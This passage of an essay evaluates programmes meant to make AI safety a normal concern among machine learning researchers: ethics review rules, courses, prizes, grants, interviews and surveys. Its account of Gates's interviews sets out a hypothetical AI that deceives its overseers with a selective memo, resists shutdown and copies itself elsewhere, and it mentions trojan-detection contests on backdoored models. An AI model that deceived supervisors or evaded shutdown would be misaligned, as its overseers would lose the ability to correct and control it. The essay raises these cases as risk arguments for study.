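ICML's *Research Ethics* also says that authors need not comprehensively address risks from general-purpose methods that people might apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". This is reasonable for a student who has made a training algorithm slightly faster and can't predict everything people will do with it. But most of the hazards that Hendrycks and Mazeika described involve general-purpose systems, and they themselves called those hazards speculative. An author can therefore follow ICML's rules without ever considering the risks that Woodside and Hendrycks most wanted the field to take seriously.

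Reviewers still reward technical progress. The 2026 ICML review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has them assess whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". A safety paper can meet this standard by improving understanding or practice, but a paper that makes AI more capable also meets it, even if it makes AI more dangerous.

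### Form-filling or a change in practice?

Critics have a good case that the rules mostly produced form-filling. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of one small part of the field, found that few authors wrote ethics statements and that many of those who did failed to engage with the ethics of their work. It criticized NeurIPS in particular for burying ethics in a long checklist, arguing that this encouraged researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

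Bengio and colleagues defended the rules as a way to prompt reflection, not to police anyone, and said that some authors had improved their papers significantly after ethics review. Ashurst and colleagues thought that one year of statements, with little guidance, was too short a trial to show what the requirement could achieve. Luccioni and colleagues said that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started their own ethics reviews, citing the one at NeurIPS as an impetus.

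The last of these points is the strongest, because an internal review can stop or redirect a project before anyone has done the work. If NeurIPS helped bring about such reviews, studies of published papers would miss much of its influence. But Luccioni and colleagues were defending a process they ran, and they gave no figures on how many projects the internal reviews had changed.

Defenders are also right that tougher penalties could backfire. If reviewers rejected papers for admitting to possible harms, authors would stop admitting to them. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward authors for being open about harm rather than punish them. But authors have little reason to think hard about harm if nothing depends on it. To get around this problem, Abuhamad and Rheault suggested a prize for the best statement.

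On balance, the rules changed what researchers disclosed more than what they worked on. They were easiest to enforce when they required a definite answer, such as a wage. For the same reason, INSAG's questions for nuclear plants had checkable answers. The rules also made it normal for reviewers to raise ethical concerns, at least on a form. Reviewers flagged 107 ICLR submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, although the conference also grew a great deal.

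Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that they can't escape a concern by trying another conference. They also suggest an ethics review near the start of a project, before authors collect data and run experiments. That would reach the student before she had spent her year, but it wouldn't give her a reason to choose a safety problem.

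## What courses, workshops and prizes were set up, and what did they achieve?

Courses, prizes and grants can give students a reason to choose safety problems. Between 2021 and 2023, people worried about AI risk set up several of each for machine learning students and researchers. One of the busiest organisers was the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs and where Woodside also worked. Many of its programmes followed recommendations the two had made in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, their 2022 series of posts.

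Courses mostly affect attitudes. Workshops can also change norms, because a subject with its own event at a major conference is easier to bring up at work. Prizes and grants change incentives. None of these programmes could directly change practices.

### Two courses

AGI Safety Fundamentals began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, with a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A second round that summer drew 268 applications, though one organiser had expected about 50. Participants read about alignment each week and discuss the readings in small online groups. According to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the 2023 course took eight weeks, plus four weeks for a project, at around four hours a week. The organisers, who now call themselves BlueDot Impact, wanted people to understand the arguments, become motivated to work on the problem, and find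 a way to do so.

Hendrycks designed the other course, Introduction to ML Safety, for people who already knew some machine learning. He worked on it for eight months, and the Center for AI Safety released it online for free in August 2022 (*Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, 2022). It has lectures, readings and homework, like a university course, partly so that universities could teach it. Students start with technical topics, such as how to spot unusual inputs, and reach existential risk near the end. The course's creators thought most existing material assumed that readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk, and they didn't expect machine learning researchers to be that open.

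This design closely follows Woodside and Hendrycks's plan for changing the culture, since students learn about problems they could publish on before anyone asks them to worry about extinction. But the people who took the course weren't necessarily sceptics. In 2023, *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* described the target audience as people interested in a research career in AI safety. The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported in its annual review that two online rounds had introduced about 100 students, researchers and engineers to the subject.

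### A summer of paid study

In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety also ran ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week programme that taught machine learning and then safety, mostly to undergraduates, and paid each student $4,500. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (Woodside, 2022) reports that over 450 people applied and the organisers admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Many students had assumed that the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. The organisers suspected 19 students of plagiarism. Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's, though that estimate is imprecise because there were so few students.

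Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said a less important one. Every graduate answered, because they had to confirm that they had completed the anonymous survey to get their final payment. The results exclude the 41 students who dropped out. If none of them had become more concerned, the share would fall from 70% to about 42%. Woodside thought the programme should have included more counterarguments, so some students may have changed their minds after hearing a one-sided case.

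The programme made some graduates less keen to research AI safety. Woodside didn't consider this a failure, since many students had joined to find out whether the work suited them.

A bigger limitation is that all but a small group of the students already had a background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that had taken AI risk seriously for years. Woodside had advertised the programme mainly through the movement. The survey therefore shows that a summer of study can make sympathetic undergraduates more concerned, but it is much weaker evidence of how the same material would affect a typical NeurIPS author.

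The stipend made a clearer difference. Most graduates said they wouldn't have taken part without it, though only five said it was their main motive. This fits Woodside and Hendrycks's view that people needed funding as well as interesting problems, but professors with secure jobs may respond differently to funding than students who can't afford an unpaid summer.

### Did the courses create new safety researchers?

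Opinions at the end of a course may not last, so it is more useful to check what people do afterwards. BlueDot Impact did this for its 2022 course, which offered places to 342 people at a cost of roughly £440 each, or about £150,000 in total. *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of them were working on AI safety when they joined. Based on a survey and online profiles, 123 were working on it roughly full time by early 2024.

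Of the 105 extra people, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had different plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't be in the field otherwise. That would be about 6% of the people offered places, at a cost of at least £7,500 each. Some of them might have entered the field anyway, since ChatGPT came out a few months after the course and made AI safety much better known.

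The 6% is similar to the estimate for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers form teams to try out research. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5–10% of future participants would become safety researchers because of it. The evaluators noted that people with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys. If the camp had converted none of the people who didn't answer, the rate would be 1.6%.

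Longer programmes trained people more intensively. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme in which 15 researchers supervised 60 fellows who were new to alignment research. About 10% of the fellows were in a PhD programme and 13% had already finished one.

These results suggest that courses can help staff the safety field, often by helping people who were already heading into it. That is worthwhile if the field is too small, as Hendrycks thought. But it doesn't change the rest of the machine learning community, and the student who worries about fraudulent emails still has to raise the subject with colleagues who never took a course.

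### A workshop with prizes for discussing extinction

The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 was a more direct attempt to change norms. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and openly discuss existential risk. According to the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, they offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. To win the second prize, papers had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or how to reduce it.

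This resembles the prize for good broader impact statements that Abuhamad and Rheault had suggested two years earlier. NeurIPS had made such statements compulsory in 2020, while the workshop made its version voluntary and paid for good ones. Someone with a finished paper on anomaly detection, for example, could write an appendix on existential risk in a few days and possibly win money without changing her research.

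The workshop was also a small part of the conference. NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*), and the safety workshop took place on 9 December, the day set aside for the 15 online workshops. One of its best paper awards went to four computer scientists at Oxford for a way to stop an AI system from causing side effects while it completes a task (University of Oxford, *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*). The award doesn't show whether the prospect of a prize led them to do the work.

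NeurIPS' willingness to host the workshop is some evidence about norms, since it shows that by late 2022 the selectors didn't consider existential risk too disreputable for the programme. However, the workshop's organisers apparently thought researchers needed to be paid to write about it.

*NeurIPS 2022*, a list of the conference's work on trustworthy machine learning, includes a social on ML safety hosted by David Krueger and Orpheus Lummis. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety helped organise socials at ICML and NeurIPS. Roughly 300 researchers came to each, equal to about 2% of the people who registered for NeurIPS in 2022. That is a good turnout for a social, but those who came were presumably more interested in safety than those who didn't.

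### Competitions and benchmarks

Competitions were closer to researchers' usual work. In the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, teams looked for trojans, hidden behaviours planted in a model that appear only under particular conditions. A model with a trojan might label photographs correctly unless they have a small yellow square in the corner. A method for finding trojans might one day help detect an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm.

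The Center for AI Safety put the cost of the competition at about $65,000, including $50,000 in prize money. Researchers could enter for the puzzle, the money or the chance of a paper, regardless of their views on extinction risk from AI. The 2023 competition added a section on making language models misbehave, and over 125 teams entered.

The ML Safety Newsletter listed several other prize competitions in 2022, covering forecasting, how well models judge their own uncertainty, and inverse scaling (finding tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones). The Center for AI Safety also offered three awards that year at ECCV, a computer vision conference, for papers on threats to a model beyond the tiny image changes that researchers usually studied.

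The Center for AI Safety's later SafeBench competition drew on Hendrycks and Mazeika's idea that a good benchmark can attract a whole research community. It offered $250,000 for new ways to measure safety, and 120 researchers had registered by the end of 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety (2024). The number of entrants is a poor measure of success because the benchmarks will affect safety culture only if other people use them.

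### Public money and free computing

The largest scheme was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. The Center for AI Safety helped start it, and *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* says the announcement followed a year of negotiation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety work, contributed $5 million.

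The National Science Foundation's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years in grants of up to $1.5 million, each lasting up to four years. A professor could use such a grant to pay a PhD student to work on safety for most of her degree, which is a much stronger incentive than a chance of winning a prize. NSF also hoped to create a community of researchers. The agency's reputation could help, because a university department is likely to respect an NSF grant even if it finds the subject odd.

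NSF refused to fund projects that made a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy. The announcement presented this as a ban on research with large capabilities externalities. A reader correctly pointed out that the rule was narrower in its wording, since a project could still qualify if it produced a real safety method that was even more useful for making AI more capable. The rule therefore addressed only part of Hendrycks and Mazeika's concern.

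The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists 11 funded projects. Most of them concern robots, vehicles, power systems or mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms. A Harvard project is about the near-term and long-term safety of generative AI, and a project at UCLA and Illinois is about checking the output of AI programs that generate sequences. NSF's director said the money sent "a clear message to the AI research community" that safety was paramount. NSF presented safety as ordinary engineering, so by its definition a researcher who makes self-driving cars safer works in the safety field, even if they think existential risk is nonsense.

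Academics also needed computers powerful enough for large models. In February 2023, the Center for AI Safety began giving safety researchers free use of a computing cluster. By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used it and produced 109 papers. Of the labs that answered a 2023 survey, 70% said their project wouldn't have been possible on the same scale without it. The cluster probably helped people who already wanted to study safety more than it attracted new ones, but it removed one practical reason for choosing another subject.

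### How one evening became 150 years of research

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned models to compare the cost-effectiveness of such programmes. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work, done now, by an average research scientist on a problem as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Work on a more relevant problem counts for more. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist.

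| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Safety group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
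| For comparison: paying a very able scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social does best by far. With rounded numbers, the model works like this:

1. About 300 people attend.
2. Some of them are professors, so the average attendee counts as about 2.2 scientists, and the whole group as 660.
3. The model follows each of them for 60 years, which gives about 40,000 years of research.
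4. The social makes this research slightly more relevant to safety, by 0.05 on a scale where adversarial robustness scores 1. The gain is 40,000 × 0.05, or 2,000 research years.
5. Research a year from now counts for 20% less than research today, and some people will leave the field or become less productive. Together these cut the total by a factor of about 14, to 143.

The unrounded answer is 150. That is half a year of a scientist's work for each person who attended a single social event, and a reader who examined the code found it surprising.

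The result depends mainly on the fourth step. If the gain in relevance were 0.005, the social would be worth 15 research years, and if attendees' work didn't change, it would be worth none. Nobody had measured the gain. The modellers asked people who ran such programmes what participants worked on and how the programme might have changed this, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They acknowledged that this method wasn't robust and said the models should inform decisions, not settle them. The discount rate greatly affects the totals but hardly changes how the social compares with the workshop and the trojan competition, because it shrinks all three by about the same factor.

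The model provides reasonable support for cheap events. Even with only a hundredth of the assumed effect, the social would produce 290 research years per million dollars, compared with 170 from paying the scientist. But only so many people will come to a social, so an organisation with millions to spend can't just hold hundreds of them.

ML Safety Scholars, at the bottom of the table, scores 19, though most graduates said in a detailed survey that it made them take safety more seriously. The social, at the top, scores about 1,500 times as much, based only on a guess about what its guests did afterwards. Part of the difference is real, since the students cost thousands of dollars each and most were years away from doing research. Still, the programmes aimed at working researchers had the weakest evidence, even though they mattered most to the argument about culture.

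The models also count only research. If the social made 300 people more comfortable mentioning AI risk to colleagues but none of them changed what they worked on, it would score zero, even though this is the sort of change in norms that Woodside and Hendrycks wanted.

Organisers could have collected better evidence. The modellers suggested comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who didn't take part. Organisers could also have asked researchers to guess how many of their colleagues worried about AI risk, as Michael and colleagues did for other opinions, and repeated the question a few years later. The evaluations of these programmes did neither, so they mostly measured recruitment. They didn't examine whether colleagues who stayed away became more willing to discuss safety.

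### What still runs in 2026

Some early efforts depended on money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable fund had helped pay for ML Safety Scholars. *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* describes another project the fund paid for. That project did outreach to AI researchers, including interviews, and closed after about six months as the money ran out.

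The table shows what happened to the main programmes. It is based partly on *CAIS Field Building*, the Center for AI Safety's list of its current and past projects, and on BlueDot Impact's *About us*.

| Programme | Early size | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (now BlueDot Impact) | 342 places in 2022 | Running, with 20 staff; over 10,000 people have taken a BlueDot course |
| Introduction to ML Safety | About 100 people in 2023 | Still listed as active |
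| ML Safety Scholars | 63 graduates in 2022 | Ended; Introduction to ML Safety replaced it |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $100,000 in prizes in 2022 | Ended |
| Trojan detection competitions | Over 125 teams in 2023 | Ended; SafeBench is still listed |
| NSF safety grants | $20 million for 2023 and 2024 | Closed to new proposals |

Other organisations have taken over much of the work with established researchers. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety held another NeurIPS workshop, this one on AI agents, and accepted 34 of 51 papers. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, reports in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) that over 300 researchers attended a workshop just before NeurIPS in December 2025.

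There is also more grant money for academics, so a professor who wants to work on safety can find funding much more easily than in 2022. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, chose 27 projects for a $10 million safety programme (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a scheme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has announced 60 grants for alignment research through a fund that now totals £27 million, more than NSF offered.

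BlueDot has grown the most. It has raised $71 million, awarded $12.6 million in grants, and now also teaches AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* puts finding "great people" first in its explanation of how the organization hopes to have an effect, and BlueDot's grants help such people change careers or start projects. BlueDot has made it much easier to join the safety field, which is a different goal from making safety a normal concern among researchers who never intend to join.

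## Can argument change a researcher's mind?

Most people who took the safety courses were already curious about the subject. It's harder to find out how researchers respond to the case for worrying when they never asked to hear it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, put that case to 97 AI researchers in Zoom interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each.

Gates picked 92 of the interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. Gates (2022) explained in *Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk given in June 2022, that the first email didn't mention danger from advanced AI because that might have attracted an unusual group of people. About 90% of the interviewees were men, their median age was around 30, and PhD students were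 the largest group. They were much more like the student with the language model than like the famous researchers Woodside and Hendrycks hoped to win over.

### An imaginary chief executive

Gates presented the alignment argument by asking the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. According to the argument, nobody knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so a highly intelligent system may fail to do exactly what its designers intended, which could be dangerous.

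The AI then notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out anything they might object to. It avoids being shut down because it can't finish its task otherwise, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The shutdown argument is that highly intelligent systems in general will have this incentive. Survey respondents had read Russell's version of it.

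Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called that one valid at some point. These counts are generous, because anyone who called an argument valid even once counted as accepting it. At some point, 58 people called the alignment argument invalid, so at least 18 called it both. One person sorted most of the answers, and nobody double-checked all of the sorting.

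The wavering is understandable because many interviewees were hearing the arguments for the first time. Most (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

### Why researchers rejected the arguments

The table lists some common objections, with the replies Gates gave in the interviews or the talk.

| Objection | Gates's reply |
|---|---|
| Normal progress in AI will solve alignment | Companies may not have enough incentive to solve it |
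| People aren't aligned with each other either | Most people have little power, and they resemble each other far more than an AI would resemble them |
| Designers will test the system and fix any faults | A system that resists being shut down may not let them |
| People can physically stop it | It may expect this and copy itself to other computers |
| People, or other AI systems, will supervise it | It may be able to deceive a human supervisor |

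Researchers also said that nobody would give an AI such a badly designed goal, or that alignment didn't need to be perfect.

The objection about testing deserves the most weight, because testing is how engineers find most faults. The shutdown argument is meant to answer it, but in 2022 that argument depended on abilities no existing system had. Gates acknowledged that current systems didn't behave this way, and sympathised with researchers who thought it was hard to predict how future systems would fail. Gates said that if AGI were several breakthroughs away, it would make sense to wait before getting really worried.

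Some people accepted that AI could be dangerous but had other priorities. Seventeen thought misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and several researchers mentioned it.

Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never exist, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Nine of them also gave a date for its arrival. Gates's team checked four of these nine conversations and found that the date came after the denial, so a few people seem to have changed their minds while they talked.

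### Would they work on it?

Gates asked 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Three already worked on it, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. This supports Woodside and Hendrycks's claim that the field lacked well-defined safety problems. Researchers who weren't interested mostly said they had other skills and priorities, or would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

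The 13 interested people were 24% of those Gates asked, but Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, to avoid annoying them. If none of the people Gates didn't ask would have been interested, the share falls to 13% of all 97.

Accepting the alignment argument made little difference to researchers' interest in working on alignment. Among people who responded to both the argument and the question about work, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who didn't. The group that didn't accept it was small, and probably more open than most sceptics because of whom Gates chose to ask. Still, about two thirds of those who accepted the argument said no to the question about work. Gates thought they had instead been answering whether they had the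 freedom to take on an alignment project close to their existing research.

Gates asked some interviewees how they would change their colleagues' attitudes to AI. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety.

### What remained five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates's team emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action at work.

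The 95% response rate is far higher than the 17% that AI Impacts got that summer, and the team sent these questions to everyone in the main group of interviewees, not just the receptive ones. Non-response bias is therefore a small problem, though people who agreed to an interview may differ from those who didn't.

The answers are harder to interpret because the question about beliefs didn't ask which way they had changed. Someone who came away more confident that AI was safe could say yes. About 45% of the people who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the rest may have come to take the argument more seriously later, but others may have found better reasons to reject it.

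The researchers were also relying on their own judgment of what had changed their beliefs, and some may have wanted to be kind to a friendly interviewer. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post about 11 of the conversations, Gates compared them to therapy, because the relationship between the two people affects how open they are. Gates also thought that established researchers have more settled views than students and need a real dialogue before they change their minds.

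There was no control group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed. This is a particular problem for early 2022, because several impressive AI systems came out between the interviews and the follow-up, including PaLM and DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Some interviewees might have become more worried about AI that spring even if Gates had never emailed them.

The 15% is probably the more useful figure, because people should find it easier to remember a new action than to judge a change in their beliefs. But Gates couldn't tell what most of the actions were. None of the people who had expressed interest in alignment work reported a new action, while a quarter of those who had said no to such work did. If the interested group had been just as likely to act, there would have been about a 4% chance that none of them reported an action. The result may be a fluke,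 but it's a reason not to treat polite interest as a sign that someone will act.

### Who is likely to be persuaded?

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, from early 2023, Gates looked for ways to predict how such conversations would go. People who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (the correlation was 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also had a higher average h-index, a measure of influence. The median h-index here was 8, which means having eight papers with at least eight citations each.

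These results count somewhat against Woodside and Hendrycks's premise that most top researchers were unsympathetic to safety. But few of the interviewees were top researchers in their sense, and the correlations may be partly due to chance. The analysis compared researchers' backgrounds with their answers in over 350 ways, and 26 of the comparisons passed the usual test of statistical significance, compared with about 18 that would be expected to pass by chance alone.

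Almost no one worried about AGI without thinking it would happen. But neither a person's forecasts nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect. The only good predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind (correlation 0.49). Of the 58 people with an answer to that question, 24 (41%) said they had. Gates mostly avoided asking people who seemed unlikely to have changed their mind, so the share among all interviewees was probably well below 41%.

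Gates also helped run a small study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, in which about 28 machine learning researchers rated eight readings and talks. They rated Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* highest and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI lowest. They generally preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers and disliked philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear. This fits Steinhardt's view that machine learning researchers have little patience for philosophical arguments. One reader pointed out, though, that the study didn't measure how much each piece changed anyone's mind, and that researchers might have liked the gentler pieces because those pieces required less of them.

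### Are the least worried researchers the least informed?

If researchers dismiss AI risk because they don't know the arguments, explaining them should help. Field (2025) tested this idea with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is a nickname for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded.

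Respondents rated how well they knew several AI safety terms. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind the shutdown argument, or had only heard the name. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among respondents who knew that term fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

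The least worried respondents were the least familiar with safety ideas, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Even that may partly come from whom Field invited. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship that Field also attended. They know the vocabulary because it's their job, and hardly any of them think an off switch is enough. Suppose eight of the roughly 25 people who knew about scalable oversight were safety researchers, and none of the eight trusted the off switch. Then about four of the other 17 did, or 24%. The gap between these 17 people and those who didn't know the term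 would be 17 percentage points instead of 26, which could easily be chance in a group that small.

Researchers can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Although most of Field's respondents didn't know about instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. About half of Gates's interviewees who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument for it once they heard it, compared with just under two thirds of those who had already heard of alignment. In the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, those who knew more about safety research supported it only slightly more.

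### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field's result could mean that people become worried because they learn about the arguments, or that they read about the arguments because they are already worried. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense has little reason to learn its vocabulary. A person's job or friends could also produce both the knowledge and the worry. For example, a student who joins a safety group will pick up the terms and probably the worries too.

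Field's survey included a test that could help separate these explanations. Respondents gave their opinions before and after reading one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. On average, respondents became slightly more worried, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

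Field took this as a sign that experts have robust worldviews, but the survey may simply have been too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so it could have detected only a large effect. Reading an extract for a few minutes is also a weak test of whether knowledge matters.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a larger change. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming AI companies continue largely unimpeded, rose from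 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The newcomers' views shifted most, perhaps because the others had already taken the arguments into account. The same pattern may appear in Gates's interviews, where almost all of the people who reported doing something new at work had never heard of alignment.

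In Field's survey, people who knew more about the arguments were more worried, but this wasn't true of the Harvard audience before the event. Everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, though, and people who knew and cared little about it had presumably stayed home. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The audience also answered again as soon as the event ended, when they might have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The result shows that an argument can sway a sympathetic public audience at least briefly, which is much less than field-builders need from machine learning researchers.

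A better experiment would recruit several hundred researchers without mentioning AI risk, then choose at random who has a long conversation about it. The others could have an equally friendly conversation about another topic, such as how to make experiments repeatable. Six months later, someone other than the interviewer would ask both groups what they knew, how worried they were and what they were working on. The first group should know more than the second. It should also be more worried if knowledge causes concern, but about equally worried if concern mainly leads people to read the literature.

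Such an experiment wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose 5% of researchers would take some step towards safety work within six months anyway, and a conversation raises this to 15%. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that held individual calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% who gave feedback straight after their first call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to, if those who gave no feedback are counted as unaffected. In a short form Arkose sent six months later, many people reported taking concrete steps. Arkose held slightly more conversations than the roughly 280 the experiment would need, but it reported no comparison with similar researchers who hadn't had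 a call. It has since closed for lack of funding.

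## Were researchers' attitudes the wrong thing to aim at?

Critics have doubted, for several reasons, that AI would become much safer even if friendly conversations led most machine learning researchers to worry about it.

### Competition between companies and states

A company that spends six months testing a model may lose its customers to a less careful rival, which can then use the revenue to build its next model. Governments face a similar problem if they think another state will gain a military advantage from AI. On this view, competition sets the pace of AI development, and if a few researchers object, their employers will overrule or replace them.

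Hendrycks and Mazeika partly accept this. They list competition separately from safety culture among the causes of accidents, and say competition can lead teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs.

Anthropic, the frontier company that makes the Claude models, is a good example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI development to slow down, yet the company was developing AI about twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026). The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. It is a rough estimate, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Globaia's summary of the findings. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the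 evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check it.

Whether worry can slow a company down depends partly on how the danger arises. Suppose two companies share a market equally, and either could raise its share to 90% by rushing while the other is careful. If each company that rushes adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster, either can reduce the danger by being careful, and one that worries enough will do so even if the other rushes. But suppose the chance is 10% whether one company rushes or both do, because one dangerous system is enough. Then a company that is careful while the other rushes loses most of its customers without reducing the danger, so no amount of worry makes being careful alone worthwhile.

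Worry about disaster can still help if both companies share it. When one company is careful, the other can gain an extra 40% of the market by rushing, but this raises the chance of disaster from zero to 10%. A company that considers a disaster more than four times as bad as losing the whole market would therefore prefer to be careful too. Two such companies would keep an agreement to be careful as long as each could check on the other, while two that cared less would both want to break it.

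Research leaders at rival companies have started to discuss limits like these. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also warned that a company could stay under a limit on loss alone while its models became much more capable, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

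These are only proposals, but they show that competition doesn't stop rivals from considering restraint. Anthropic has also argued that the world should have the option of a verifiable slowdown or pause, according to The Decoder.

Agreements between states are harder to check. In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons, partly on the advice of scientists such as the biologist Matthew Meselson, and in 1972 it signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its own programme and recruited thousands of scientists for it. Scientists' concern had helped change US policy, but inspections were still needed.

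### Decisions inside a few companies

Even if attitudes matter, tens of thousands of researchers may be the wrong people to persuade. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and computing worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A professor who starts to worry about such models can't decide whether a company trains one or how long it spends on testing.

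Many researchers inside the companies don't get to decide either. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If that's right, a worried researcher's findings might never reach the colleagues she hoped to convince.

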